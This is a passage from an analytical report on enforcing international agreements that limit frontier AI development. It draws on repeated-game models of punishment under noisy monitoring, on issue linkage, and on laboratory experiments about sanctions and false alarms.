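The best length of punishment depends on how often punishments occur in equilibrium. If the chance that a country has to start a punishment after a period of cooperation is low enough, the best punishment is the smallest the model allows. The complaining country imposes its tariff for one period, the accused does not retaliate, and cooperation resumes. This holds when the chance is below 25% with a discount factor of 0.5, or below about 13% with a discount factor of 0.9, according to Park's formula. Above a higher limit, about 44%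 in the numerical example, the best punishment is a permanent tariff war. Between the two limits, the best length can be intermediate.

Countries can deter hidden barriers either by responding to weaker evidence or by punishing for longer. Responding to weaker evidence works better when signals are accurate, and it costs little with a one-sided tariff because the complaining country recovers part of the loss. When signals are poor, it mostly produces more false alarms, and longer punishments deter better. In Park's simulations, the third party helps a great deal when signals are fairly accurate and hardly at all when they are very noisy.

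The preference for small punishments is consistent with Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, because their cartel punishes everyone at once and every member loses money each time. Park's result depends on the punisher gaining something. A state that stopped selling chips to a suspect would usually lose money from the start, so states would be more likely to stay silent about suspected violations than to invent them. Park also finds that private signals cannot support any cooperation when the accused can retaliate almost immediately, because the country that starts the punishment then has no initial gain. The same happens when one country is so small that its tariffs barely affect prices. For AI, this is a fairly strong argument for a neutral body that announces findings, even if it has no better information than the members and no power over them.

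Park also finds that countries relying on private signals should tolerate some hidden protection. Near free trade, slightly higher barriers do almost no harm, and tolerating them makes a tariff war less likely. Porter had reached a similar result for cartels. An AI agreement could likewise benefit from ignoring small excesses over a compute limit, but only if the harm rises gradually. The argument does not hold if the limit marks a level at which a system becomes dangerous.

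### Waiting for more evidence

Members could also collect findings for a while before responding. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) analyses the timing of information, and the running example shows the benefit of waiting.

Suppose the false-alarm rate is 20% and the detection probability is 60%, but the states are more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99. Perfect compliance is then worth 100. If the members respond to each alarm with a joint punishment just large enough to deter cheating, they lose an average of 0.5 per period and the agreement is worth 50. Suppose instead that they review the evidence every two periods and punish only if both periods produced an alarm. Honest states are then punished after 4% of reviews. The punishment has to be about five times as large, because a single period of cheating raises the chance of a double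 alarm by only 8 percentage points. The average loss is still 0.5, but it now occurs once every two periods, so the agreement is worth 75. Reviewing every three periods raises the value to 83. Reviewing every four would require a punishment larger than the whole value of the agreement.

This only works if states do not learn the findings before the review. A state that knew the first period had produced no alarm could cheat in the second without any risk. A neutral monitoring body might keep interim results secret, but states with their own satellites would know part of the answer. Waiting also gives a breakout more time. Members could not use delayed reviews if the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which a response comes too late, is short. Frequent reviews also have a drawback. Park notes, in discussing Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, that letting players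 change their actions more often can make cooperation impossible, because it gives them more ways to cheat.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) builds explicit statistical tests into a repeated game. The players agree to choose between actions at random, with set probabilities. They see one another's actions but not the probabilities used to choose them, so an honest player can look suspicious after an unlucky run. Players cooperate until a test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is keeping to the agreement, then punish for ever. Anti-doping authorities also use statistical tests in the Athlete Biological Passport, which tracks an athlete's blood and other markers over time.

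One of their tests is sequential and keeps a score for each player, starting at 1. After each action, the test multiplies the score by the frequency of that action in the player's record so far, divided by the agreed frequency. The score tends to stay low for an honest player and grows for a steady cheater. If two players punish only when a score reaches 40, the probability that they will ever punish wrongly is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. By contrast, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate in each period has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm within 50 periods.

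The sequential test can be slow. With the payoffs of the running example and a discount factor of 0.9, the theorem requires detection within about six rounds on average. The upper bound on the detection time is far longer. Its first term alone is about 3,000 rounds for a cheater whose behaviour differs by 10 percentage points from the agreed proportions. Actual detection could be much faster, but the test suits frequent measurements better than yearly inspections. Five-minute power readings would supply 3,000 observations in just over ten days, although the test assumes independent observations and readings from one site would not be independent.

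More seriously, the guarantee of detection covers only players who cheat in the same way from the start. A player could comply for a long time and then cheat while its good record still kept its score low.

Their batch test avoids this by dividing the game into blocks and judging each on its own. It deters any pattern of cheating, up to a small gain, and players have good reason to carry out the punishment after almost any history. But it no longer limits the chance of false punishment over the whole game. Suppose two players choose between two actions, and the test allows a gap of 10 percentage points. With blocks of 400 rounds, Capitaine and colleagues' formula limits the false-alarm rate to 0.27% per block for the two players together, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 250 blocks could still be almost 50%. A cheater can also stay within the allowed gap or take the most profitable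 actions early in a block.

For an AI agreement, the batch test's weakness seems easier to tolerate, because a breakout would probably come after a period of compliance, a pattern the sequential test handles badly. Members could reduce the effect of false alarms by making the punishment temporary, though Capitaine and colleagues analyse only permanent punishment.

### Why members may forgive

Once an alarm goes off, both sides would often be better off ignoring it. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, each state loses 2.4 units during the three-period suspension, and both could avoid the loss by agreeing to restart at once, which economists call renegotiation. Green and Porter argue that firms do not forgive because they understand that the cartel depends on the price wars. That explains why no firm would ignore the trigger alone, but it does not rule out all of them agreeing to make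 an exception.

The threat of suspension can still deter cheating if members forgive a few alarms. With a three-period suspension, cheating becomes profitable once a state expects the others to forgive more than 18% of alarms. With a five-period suspension, the limit would rise to 46%. Members who expect to be lenient could therefore agree to longer suspensions than they would otherwise need, but any false alarm they failed to forgive would then lead to a longer suspension.

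Talking before punishing can weaken cooperation. Park describes Ludema's (2001) argument that the WTO's dispute procedure does this by limiting countries to punishments they would not negotiate away. Ludema assumes perfect monitoring, under which harsh threats do no harm because nobody carries them out. Park replies that weaker punishments can be an advantage when monitoring makes errors.

One-sided punishments are also harder to renegotiate. If the accused has to hand over part of its compute allowance, the other state gains from the punishment and will not give it up for nothing. In a joint suspension, neither state has this reason to keep the punishment in place. This is a second reason to prefer sanctions that compensate the other members, in addition to their smaller waste, and it may matter more in practice.

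### War as a punishment

Even war, the most destructive punishment, can follow the same logic. In *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared 2010), an aggressive country demands concessions from a rival in every period and can go to war to take them. Sometimes the rival is unable to make a concession, but the aggressor cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling. If the aggressor never fought, the rival would always claim to be unable. So wars happen in equilibrium, although both countries know that war is wasteful and that the aggressor may be punishing a rival that could not concede.

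Yared's example is the conflict between the United States and the Barbary States of North Africa. The United States missed several tribute payments, partly because its budget was small and Congress objected. Tripoli kept raising its demands, and war broke out in 1801. The war ended in 1805 with some of the American debt forgiven, but payments lapsed again and a second war followed in 1815.

The model produces a similar sequence. The aggressor responds to early failures by demanding more next time, since both sides prefer this to fighting. After several failures, the demands are so large that only the threat of war can enforce them. If war follows, it may be temporary, with the aggressor later returning to peace. Such forgiveness is possible because the aggressor can tell so little about why a concession was missed. With richer evidence, efficient punishment would have to be all or nothing,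 as in Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti's cartel model.

Yared finds that countries can keep forgiving each other and returning to peace only if they are patient, war does them great harm and concessions do them little. Otherwise they end up in permanent war.

Members of an AI agreement could also struggle to tell inability from refusal. A government might fail to shut down a hidden cluster because it cannot find it, or because it runs the cluster itself. Yared's model suggests that the other members could forgive several such failures if everyone would be much worse off should the agreement collapse and compliance is not too burdensome. It also shows how they could gradually move towards using force by answering each failure with a larger demand. Extra inspections, which the model leaves out, could show whether the government was unable or unwilling to comply.

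## Models of linkage: punishing on one issue for cheating on another

Linkage lets members threaten to suspend cooperation on a second issue when a violator would gain more by cheating on the first than it would lose from suspended cooperation on that issue alone. Economists first worked out its logic for firms that compete in several markets, then applied it to governments, mostly in trade and environmental policy.

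### Spare deterrence

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) analyses when competing in more than one market helps firms keep prices high. The same reasoning applies to two states with commitments on two issues, A and B. Suppose for now that each state can see exactly what the other does.

| | Gain from cheating | Loss if cooperation ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Issue A | 4 | 10 |
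| Issue B | 6 | 4 |
| Both issues | 10 | 14 |

If the states punish cheating only on the issue concerned, they will keep their commitments on A and break those on B. Suppose instead that any violation ends cooperation on both issues. A state that cheats might as well cheat on both at once, because the penalty is the same. It would gain 10 and lose 14, so the states keep both commitments. Linkage works here because the 6 units of spare deterrence on A exceed the 2-unit shortfall on B.

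*Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example of two firms that share a market at the monopoly price. Either could take the whole market for one period by undercutting the other, but the threat of a permanent price war prevents this if the discount factor, δ, is at least 0.5. In a second market, where the effective discount factor is δ² (because the firms meet there half as often, say), δ must be at least 0.707. If the firms link the two markets, they need only meet the sum of the two conditions, δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds when δ is at least 0.618. Firms with a discount factor of 0.65 could therefore keep prices high in both markets if they link them, but only in the first if they don't.

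Linkage adds nothing in this model when the issues are alike. If both resembled A, a state would gain 8 by cheating on both and lose 20, but the commitments would hold without linkage. If both resembled B, it would gain 12 and lose 8, so neither commitment would hold even with linkage. Linkage can help only if the penalty is larger than needed to deter cheating on one issue and too small on the other.

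With perfect monitoring, linkage also does no harm. *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (Limão 2002) points out that a state can cheat on everything at once whether or not the issues are linked. Linkage only gives the other states more ways to punish it, so they can still enforce anything they could enforce without linkage. This argument no longer holds if states sometimes punish by mistake.

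### When the issues affect each other

Adding up gains and losses assumes that a government values the result on one issue the same amount whatever happens on the other. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, drops this assumption and finds that linkage can then help even when the issues are alike.

Suppose that a government gains 6 and risks 5 by cheating on either of two issues, so neither commitment holds alone. If a second success matters less to the government than the first, cheating on both might gain it 9 rather than 12. If a second failure hurts more than the first, losing cooperation on both might cost it 12 rather than 10. Linkage would then deter cheating on both issues, even though neither had spare deterrence. Spagnolo calls such issues substitutes. *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion* describes the same effect among firms,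 for which taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets make each extra unit of profit worth less.

Issues can also be complements, so that cheating on one makes cheating on the other more rewarding. A government may then be tempted to cheat on both at once, with or without linkage. Handing the issues to separate independent agencies, such as a central bank, can guard against this because the agencies may be unable to coordinate a joint violation. Spagnolo finds that linkage can harm cooperation if it rules out this kind of delegation and the issues have similar amounts of deterrence to spare. Governments do better still if they can both delegate and link.

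In these examples a state either keeps a commitment or breaks it. Limão studies commitments that states can make stronger or weaker. The model has two identical countries that are tempted to set tariffs too high and taxes on polluting production too low. Limão finds that if a government's preferences over tariffs and pollution taxes are independent, linkage weakens the policy that was easier to enforce and strengthens the other.

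For example, suppose the threat of a tariff war is just enough to keep trade free, while pollution taxes are well below the best level. A very small departure from an ideal policy does almost no harm, so the countries could introduce a very small tariff with little loss. This would reduce the temptation to cheat on tariffs, and the threat of a tariff war could then also help enforce higher pollution taxes. The countries' total welfare would rise, but trade would be less free, and both policies would make consumers pay more for imported goods. A government that could not compensate these consumers might reject linkage. Limão notes that laboratory experiments with firms have found a similar trade-off between markets.

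Linkage can strengthen both policies if they are strategic complements, that is, if raising one makes raising the other more worthwhile. For example, a tariff on cars increases domestic car production and the pollution it causes, which can make a pollution tax more valuable. A government that cheats by raising the tariff then has less reason to cheat by cutting the tax. Spagnolo would call these issues substitutes, because the gains from cheating on them partly replace each other. In Limão's model, this happens only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care a lot about it, and the industries that compete with imports lack powerful lobbies.

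Governments may meet all three conditions in some industries, but the conditions are demanding. Ederington (2002), in *Trade and Domestic Policy Linkage in International Agreements*, likewise argues that the benefits of linking trade to domestic policy may be smaller than people commonly think.

### How false alarms spread

Now suppose monitors still catch every violation but also raise false alarms, at a rate of 2% per period on issue A and 10% on issue B. If members punish on each issue separately, an honest state loses an average of 0.02 × 10 + 0.10 × 4 = 0.6 per period. If either alarm ends cooperation on both issues, the chance of at least one false alarm is 11.8%, and the average loss rises to 0.118 × 14 = 1.65. Nearly all the increase comes from false alarms on B, which now also end cooperation on A.

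Thomas and Willig (2006) call this kind of risk "contagion" in *The risk of contagion from multimarket contact*. The earlier working paper by Thomas illustrates the mechanism with two markets. In each market, there is a one in four chance that weak demand will look like cheating. If the firms treat the markets separately, the probability that cooperation collapses in both is one in 16. If trouble in either market starts a price war in both, that probability rises to seven in 16, and the firms can no longer keep cooperating in just one market.

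States can avoid much of this loss by withdrawing only as much cooperation on the other issue as deterrence requires. In the two-issue example, the minimal sufficient sanction is 4 / 0.98, or about 4.1, for a violation on A and 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7, for one on B. Members could respond to an alarm on A by partially suspending A alone. After an alarm on B, they could suspend B completely and withdraw another 2.7 units of cooperation on A. Both commitments would still hold, and an honest state would lose an average of 0.75 per period. It would lose more than twice as much under a rule that ends cooperation on both issues after any violation, and the harsher sanction would not deter any additional violations.

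### Why a noisy issue can help

Members could also treat a state leniently after an alarm on one issue and punish it severely after alarms on both. False alarms rarely coincide, so honest states would seldom face the severe punishment.

Thomas gives an example in which the false-alarm rate is 40% in one market and 10% in the other, with a discount factor of 0.75. If the firms treat the markets separately, they can cooperate only in the market with the 10% rate, and each firm's future profits are worth 1.6 times the monopoly profit for one period. Linking the markets lets them cooperate in both and raises that multiple to 2.2.

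The linked firms do not punish at all after an alarm in the 10% market alone. Cheating there is still a large risk, because there is a 40% chance that the other market will produce a false alarm in the same period, and the punishment for a double alarm would destroy almost all of the value of cooperation. If the other market almost never produced false alarms, a firm could cheat, expect the lenient response to a single alarm and blame the alarm on bad luck. The others could not solve this by making the response to a double alarm ever harsher, because they have a limited amount of cooperation to withdraw.

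Thomas concludes from this that a market can help enforce cooperation in another only if it is itself noisy enough. In the two-issue example, a quiet issue adds little because false alarms on A and B coincide only once in 500 periods. If members raised the response to a double alarm to the maximum of 14 and softened the other responses as far as they could, an honest state's average loss would fall only from 0.75 to 0.74.

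Thomas's conclusion mainly concerns issues on which cooperation already holds without linkage. When cooperation on the noisy issue cannot hold alone, a well-monitored issue can support it directly, as A does for B, and Thomas proves that this can work for firms too. The result also does not make noise desirable. If the rate in Thomas's noisier market fell from 40% to 20%, linkage would add nothing, but cooperation would be worth 2.8 rather than 2.2. Wen and Zheng (2024), in *An observability paradox in linked enforcement*, also find that errors in observing at least one of several linked games can help players cooperate.

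### Many issues at once

With only two issues, members have little evidence to combine. Matsushima (2001), in *Multimarket contact, imperfect monitoring, and implicit collusion*, proved that firms that meet in enough markets can come close to full cooperation despite imperfect monitoring, which they could not do in a single market with the same poor monitoring. According to Matsushima, the firms hardly need to be more patient than they would be with perfect monitoring.

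The earlier example of two states that suspend their limits after an alarm shows why. Each issue has a 10% false-alarm rate, and perfect compliance would again be worth 10 per issue.

| Linked issues | Response to alarms | Value per issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Suspend it for 4 periods after any alarm | 7.6 |
| 2 | Suspend both for 3 periods after any alarm | 6.8 |
| 10 | Suspend all for 8 periods after 4 or more alarms | 9.4 |
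| 100 | End all cooperation after 20 or more alarms | 9.8 |

Linking two issues makes the states worse off because an alarm on either one suspends both. With a hundred issues, honest states see about ten false alarms per period, but twenty or more only about once in 500 periods. Cheating on one issue raises the chance of reaching twenty by just over a tenth of a percentage point. That increase is enough to deter cheating because, at twenty alarms, the state would lose cooperation on all hundred issues.

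These figures assume that errors on different issues are independent, which matters a great deal with a hundred issues. Suppose a shared fault, such as faulty software or a dishonest informant that all the monitors rely on, sets off every alarm once in a hundred periods. The states would then end their cooperation by mistake about six times as often. Cooperation would be worth less, and a state would gain by cheating on a single issue. Members could get many signals to combine by monitoring a group of data centres separately, but only if the same error did not affect many sites at once.

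When any single alarm suspends everything, correlated errors cause fewer wrongful suspensions than independent ones. If every false alarm on issue A coincided with one on issue B, the chance of a wrongful suspension would be 10% rather than 11.8%. *Limiting Cross-Retaliation when Punishment is Limited* (Chisik and Onder, 2010) reports a similar result from an earlier model by Chisik, in which linkage may cause more trade disputes when errors on the two issues are imperfectly correlated, but not when they are perfectly correlated.

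### Rules that require or forbid linkage

A treaty can require linkage, forbid it or leave the choice to its members. *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions* (Conconi 2001) compares these options using a framework Conconi developed with Perroni. Countries in the framework negotiate over trade and pollution, and some can make agreements that exclude others. The agreements are binding, so the problem is getting countries to join rather than catching cheaters.

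Under conditionality, a country must cooperate on both trade and pollution or on neither. This can keep a reluctant country in the pollution agreement if it values trade more than it dislikes cutting pollution. But if the cuts are expensive, it may leave both agreements and still benefit from the others' cuts. The others might want to respond by ending their cuts while continuing to trade among themselves, which would stop the free riding. Conditionality forbids this, so it can make leaving more attractive.

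Under separation, countries cannot exclude another country from trade for leaving the pollution agreement. This usually weakens cooperation but can occasionally strengthen it. A country gains by leaving only if the others keep cutting pollution without it. If they cannot sustain the smaller agreement without trade sanctions, the pollution agreement collapses when the country leaves, so it has no reason to leave.

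Open rules let countries choose how to combine the issues. None of the three options is best in general. Conconi finds that conditionality suits environmental problems whose costs are small compared with the effects of trade policy, and that separation may suit large ones such as climate change. Limits on frontier AI seem closer to the large problems, because states would give up a lot by accepting them and could benefit from other states' restraint without joining. This is a reason to be cautious about requiring states to accept all of an AI agreement or none of it.

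Chisik and Onder argue for limiting cross-retaliation when members also limit the size of punishments, as in the World Trade Organization. In their example, two countries choose low, medium or high protection in each of two sectors. If both choose low protection in both sectors, each earns 10 per sector, or 20 in total. A country that switches to medium protection in one sector earns 16 there, and its partner earns 1.

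The partner may respond only with a measure of the same level. If it responds in the same sector, both earn 4 there and 10 in the other sector, for a total of 14. If it responds in the other sector, the violator keeps the 16 and earns 1 in the other sector, for a total of 17. Compared with full cooperation, same-sector retaliation lowers the violator's total by 6 per period, and cross-retaliation lowers it by only 3. The threat of permanent retaliation deters this violation if the discount factor is at least one half for same-sector retaliation, or at least two thirds for cross-retaliation.

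The partner also earns 17 under cross-retaliation and 14 under same-sector retaliation. Once a violation has happened, both countries would therefore choose cross-retaliation, which deters less, unless a rule prevented it. This gives states a reason to restrict cross-retaliation in advance, even if they would want to use it later.

The argument depends on the limit on punishment. If the countries could threaten a complete breakdown in both sectors, a discount factor of about 0.47 would be enough. The argument also depends on how the rules define an equal response. The same medium-level measure lowers the violator's payoff by 12 in the sector where it cheated but by only 9 in the other. If the rules required equal damage instead of an equal measure, the partner could remove this difference by retaliating a little harder in the other sector.

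Same-sector retaliation works better here because it takes away the advantage gained by cheating. Something similar could be true of compute limits. If a state exceeds a cap to get ahead of a rival, the rival could remove the lead by matching the extra training, whereas a tariff would leave the lead intact. But matching would also produce more of the AI development that the agreement was supposed to prevent, a harm that the trade model does not include.

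### When linkage beats a confined sanction

Members have little reason to link issues when a sanction confined to one issue is large enough to deter cheating on it. If cooperation on issue B were worth 7 to each state rather than 4, suspending B alone could deter cheating despite the 10% false-alarm rate, and cooperation on issue A would not be at risk. When the confined sanction is too small, linkage can help only if the other issue has more deterrence than it needs, as A does in the example, or if the issues interact in a way that makes cheating on both at once less attractive.

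Even then, states may be better off without a commitment on B. In the example, enforcing it makes an honest state lose an average of 0.67 per period to wrongful sanctions. If the loss of 4 is the whole future value of cooperation on B and the discount factor is 0.9, that cooperation is worth only 0.44 per period. Linkage would then deter cheating on B but leave both states worse off than if they had dropped the commitment. Thomas finds a similar limit for firms that use a well-monitored market to support cooperation in a noisy one. At a false-alarm rate of 25%, weak demand and wrongful punishments together eliminate half of what the firms would otherwise earn in the noisy market. Above 50%, the firms do better by not cooperating there.

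Missed violations are a better reason for linkage than false alarms. In *Policy Linkage and Uncertainty in International Agreements*, Ederington (2003) shows that states should prefer separate agreements when they may wrongly believe that a partner has cheated, and linked ones when cheating may go unnoticed. Suppose monitors never raise false alarms but miss half of the violations on each issue, independently. Linked sanctions still deter cheating. A state that cheats on B gains 6 but loses an average of 7 to sanctions. A state that cheats on both issues gains 10 but loses an average of 10.5, because monitors catch at least one of the two violations 75% of the time. Honest states are never sanctioned, so the larger threat does not hurt them.

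Monitors of an AI agreement would make both kinds of mistake, and probably more often on safety commitments than on compute. Linkage is therefore most promising for safety commitments that leave clear evidence when a state breaks them but whose own sanctions are too small to deter cheating. Members should require stronger evidence to suspend cooperation on a second issue than on the first, because wrongly suspending both would harm an honest state more.

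## Laboratory experiments on punishment under noise and on linkage

Members of a real agreement might never learn whether an alarm was false. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the error rate and records what each player really chose, and can therefore count the wrongful punishments and calculate how much they reduced players' earnings. The players are mostly students who stand to win a few dollars and do not answer to voters or generals, so their choices are probably better evidence of how people react to unreliable information than of how large a sanction a government would need.

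### Leniency when moves go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 volunteers play a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory. Each of the two players in this game gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperating took 2 points from a player and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment, while defecting took nothing. Games lasted about eight rounds.

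In the main treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight. Players knew this rate and learned when the computer had reversed their own choice. They saw only the final version of their partner's choice, so they could not tell a mistake from a deliberate defection.

With a benefit of 3, no equilibrium involves cooperation, and players cooperated only 32% of the time. With larger benefits they cooperated 49–61% of the time and were slow to punish. About two thirds kept cooperating after a partner's first defection, compared with 42% in a control treatment without errors.

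Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies people were using, then simulated how many points each strategy would earn per game against the mix of strategies in that treatment.

| Strategy | Benefit of 3 | Benefit of 4 | Benefit of 5 | Benefit of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 3.7 | 8.5 | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Defect for ever after one defection | 3.0 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
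| Copy the partner's last move | 2.4 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 29.0 |
| Defect only after two defections in a row | 1.5 | 8.7 | 14.7 | 29.7 |
| Defect for ever after three bad rounds in a row | 1.8 | 9.0 | 14.7 | 29.2 |

When cooperation brought large gains, with a benefit of 8, punishing at once and never forgiving earned about a fifth less than the best strategy. Players could avoid most of that loss either by waiting for more defections before punishing or by forgiving quickly. Copying the partner's last move punishes the first defection, but it earned almost as much as the best strategy.

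Waiting for a second apparent defection before punishing helps because two mistakes are much less likely than one. A player who always tries to cooperate appears to defect in 12.5% of rounds, but in both of two given rounds only 1.6% of the time. A player who always tries to defect appears to defect in both rounds 77% of the time. Waiting therefore raises the ratio of detections to false alarms from 7 to 49. Reviewing evidence every two periods helped in the repeated-game models for the same reason.

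A partner can exploit this patience by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which will rarely set off a punishment that requires two defections in a row. The patient strategy is therefore not an equilibrium. Hardly anyone in the experiment exploited it. With a benefit of 8, the best exploitative strategy that Fudenberg and colleagues considered would have earned only 0.2% more than the best cooperative one, though with a benefit of 4 the difference was about 5%. A government with a staff of analysts would be more likely to notice the opportunity, so openly ignoring every first alarm under an AI agreement would be risky.

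The players' leniency seems to come more from calculation than from kindness, since their generosity when given a chance to give money to a stranger did not predict how lenient they were. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to states. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, reports a successful replication in 2016.

But in this game the partner lost points when the computer reversed a move, whereas a false alarm about a data centre's compute harms nobody until the members respond to it. An immediate response to an alarm is therefore harder to justify.

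### Cooperation as signals get noisier

Monitors of an AI agreement might see only an aggregate figure, such as a shortfall in the world's count of chips. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, tested a similar situation in a game based on Green and Porter's cartel model. After each round, two players saw a single number, which tended to be higher if they had cooperated.

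The experiment had five noise levels, from no noise to a treatment with no signal, and games lasted ten rounds on average. Players cooperated less as noise increased. At low noise they fell short of the best equilibrium. At the two highest levels, where theory predicts no cooperation, they still cooperated somewhat. With experience they moved closer to the theory's predictions, cooperating more when noise was low and less when it was high.

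In the best equilibrium of this game, a sufficiently bad signal ends cooperation for good, but participants did not punish this way. In all but one of the noise treatments, the strategy that best fitted the data was to cooperate whenever the latest signal was above a cut-off. One good signal was then enough to end a punishment, so its length depended partly on luck and bore little relation to the optimal lengths in the repeated-game models.

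A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019), compared perfect information with noisy signals that both players saw and noisy signals that each saw privately. Players sustained cooperation in all three cases. They used more lenient and more complex strategies when monitoring was imperfect, which reduced the damage from noise.

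Reacting quickly may help less than expected. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing their output in a market with noisy prices. Quick reactions normally support cooperation because they leave a cheater less time to profit, but this advantage disappeared when monitoring was imperfect. This is a reason for members of an AI agreement to allow time for an inspection before reacting, except in a possible breakout.

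### What sanctions cost once errors are counted

In the games described so far, players could punish only by ceasing to cooperate. Other experiments let players pay to reduce a particular player's earnings, which is closer to a tariff or a cut in chip supplies. These experiments usually use a public goods game, in which each member of a group can keep some money or contribute it to a project that benefits everyone.

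*Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) reports an experiment in which 339 students at the University of New South Wales played in groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a player either kept 20 points or contributed all of them, which gave each of the three group members 10 points. Each player would earn 30 points if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

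In the noisy treatments, the public record wrongly showed 10% of contributions as non-contributions but always showed real non-contributions correctly. The false-alarm rate was therefore 10% and the detection probability was 100%. Some groups had no sanctions. In the others, a player could spend up to 5 points on punishing each of the other two players, and each point spent took 3 points from the target under mild sanctions or 6 under severe ones.

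The average contributions and the payoff rules let us calculate what players would have earned per round before sanctions, and how much the sanctions cost punishers and their targets combined.

| Records | Sanctions | Earnings before sanctions | Cost of sanctions | Net earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | None | 22.80 | – | 22.80 |
| Accurate | Mild | 26.20 | 2.54 | 23.66 |
| Accurate | Severe | 28.81 | 3.36 | 25.45 |
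| 10% false alarms | None | 22.02 | – | 22.02 |
| 10% false alarms | Mild | 24.80 | 5.70 | 19.10 |
| 10% false alarms | Severe | 28.02 | 4.54 | 23.48 |

Sanctions increased contributions in every case. With false alarms, though, mild sanctions took away twice as many points as they added, and players ended up with fewer than the 20 points they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Severe sanctions added about as many points as they took away.

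There is fairly good evidence that severe sanctions did better than mild ones under noise (p = 0.033). The evidence that mild sanctions did worse than none is weaker. Ambrus and Greiner find a significant loss in a regression, but a simpler comparison of group averages shows no significant difference (p = 0.32).

Wrongful punishment accounted for little of the direct cost of mild sanctions. If false records of non-contribution drew as much punishment as true ones, about 7% of the punishment points went to contributors falsely recorded as free riders. Another 12% went to players whose records correctly showed a contribution, whom others punished out of spite or for earlier behaviour. The remaining 80% or so went to real free riders. Mild sanctions were expensive mainly because free riding continued and other players kept paying to punish it.

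Under severe sanctions most players contributed, so a larger share of the punishment was undeserved. By the same calculation, about half of it fell on players who had contributed in that round. The models predict this pattern when sanctions work.

After being punished, free riders became more likely to contribute and contributors became less likely to. The drop among contributors was smaller when the player's record had been wrong, perhaps because the player could see that the others had made an honest mistake. Members of an AI agreement might similarly limit the damage from a wrongful sanction by publishing the evidence they relied on.

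The success of severe sanctions in the laboratory may not carry over to states. Ambrus and Greiner showed each player the others' records in random order and without names, so a player could not easily single out a punisher for revenge. The experiment therefore avoided the main danger of severe sanctions, which is escalation. A government would know who had imposed a tariff on it and could retaliate.

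### Punishing despite doubt

According to the models, sanctioners should ask for stronger evidence, where possible, when signals are poor. Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni found in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* that people do nearly the opposite. In their experiment at the University of Bonn, 192 participants, mostly students, played in groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 units per round and could contribute any number of them, and every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each group member.

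Players received signals about one another's contributions, and these signals were accurate 100%, 90% or 50% of the time. An inaccurate signal showed a random number, and different players could see different numbers for the same person. Each unit a player spent on punishment took 3 units from the target.

| Accuracy of signals | Punishment per opportunity | Average contribution | Average earnings |
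| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.28 | 16.8 | 36.7 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 16.4 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 11.3 | 31.2 |
| 50%, no sanctions | – | 8.8 | 35.3 |

The earnings in the second and fourth rows follow from the payoff rules. Players punished at 25% of their opportunities when signals were wrong half the time, compared with 13% when signals were accurate. Each punishment was slightly smaller, and its size depended less on the signal. Free riders could therefore expect milder punishment and contributors harsher punishment, so cheating carried less extra risk.

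When signals were 50% accurate, the option to punish reduced each player's earnings by about 4 units per round. At 90% accuracy it made little difference, since players with accurate signals but no sanctions would also have earned 35.5. Ambrus and Greiner's mild sanctions did worse at a similar error rate, even though their games were much longer, which gave players more time to learn. Only the difference in punishment between the 100% and 50% treatments is statistically significant, so the exact level of noise at which sanctions stop being worthwhile is uncertain.

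People may be more careful when they judge a dispute from outside. In Baumann and Friehe's experiment, *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, one player could take money from another, and a third player decided whether to punish. The third players responded to the quality of the evidence but not to the size of the sanction, although a heavier sanction does more harm when the accused is innocent.

Potential violators in that experiment also responded to the chance of punishment but ignored its severity. Sousa (2010) similarly found that sanctions did not promote cooperation when players could seldom enforce them. Both results count against Becker's idea of rare but heavy penalties. Ambrus and Greiner's players did respond to severity, perhaps because they experienced the sanctions repeatedly. Governments would read an agreement more closely than students read their instructions, but they still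 might not take seriously a threat that nobody had ever carried out.

In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) let group members vote on whether to punish someone. Majority voting led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, both with accurate information and with noise. This was mainly because groups punished contributors less. The result supports requiring a vote before a sanction in an AI agreement, if the vote can take place within the response window.

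### Linking one game to another

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) study whether groups can use trade to enforce contributions to a global public good, such as limiting climate change. Members of the agreement they describe contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on everyone else. Outsiders can respond with their own tariffs.

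Suppose each of five countries gains 3 by not contributing, and free trade with another country is worth 1 more than a tariff war with it. A country that joins the agreement has free trade only with the other members, and one that stays out has free trade only with the other outsiders. If three of the other four have joined, joining brings free trade with two more countries than staying out. That is worth 2, which is less than the 3 gained by not contributing, so a country gains by joining only if all four of the others do. If free trade were worth 3 more per partner, a country would gain by joining once three of the others had.

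Full membership and no membership are therefore both equilibria. With retaliation, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so joining is risky for a country that doubts the rest will follow.

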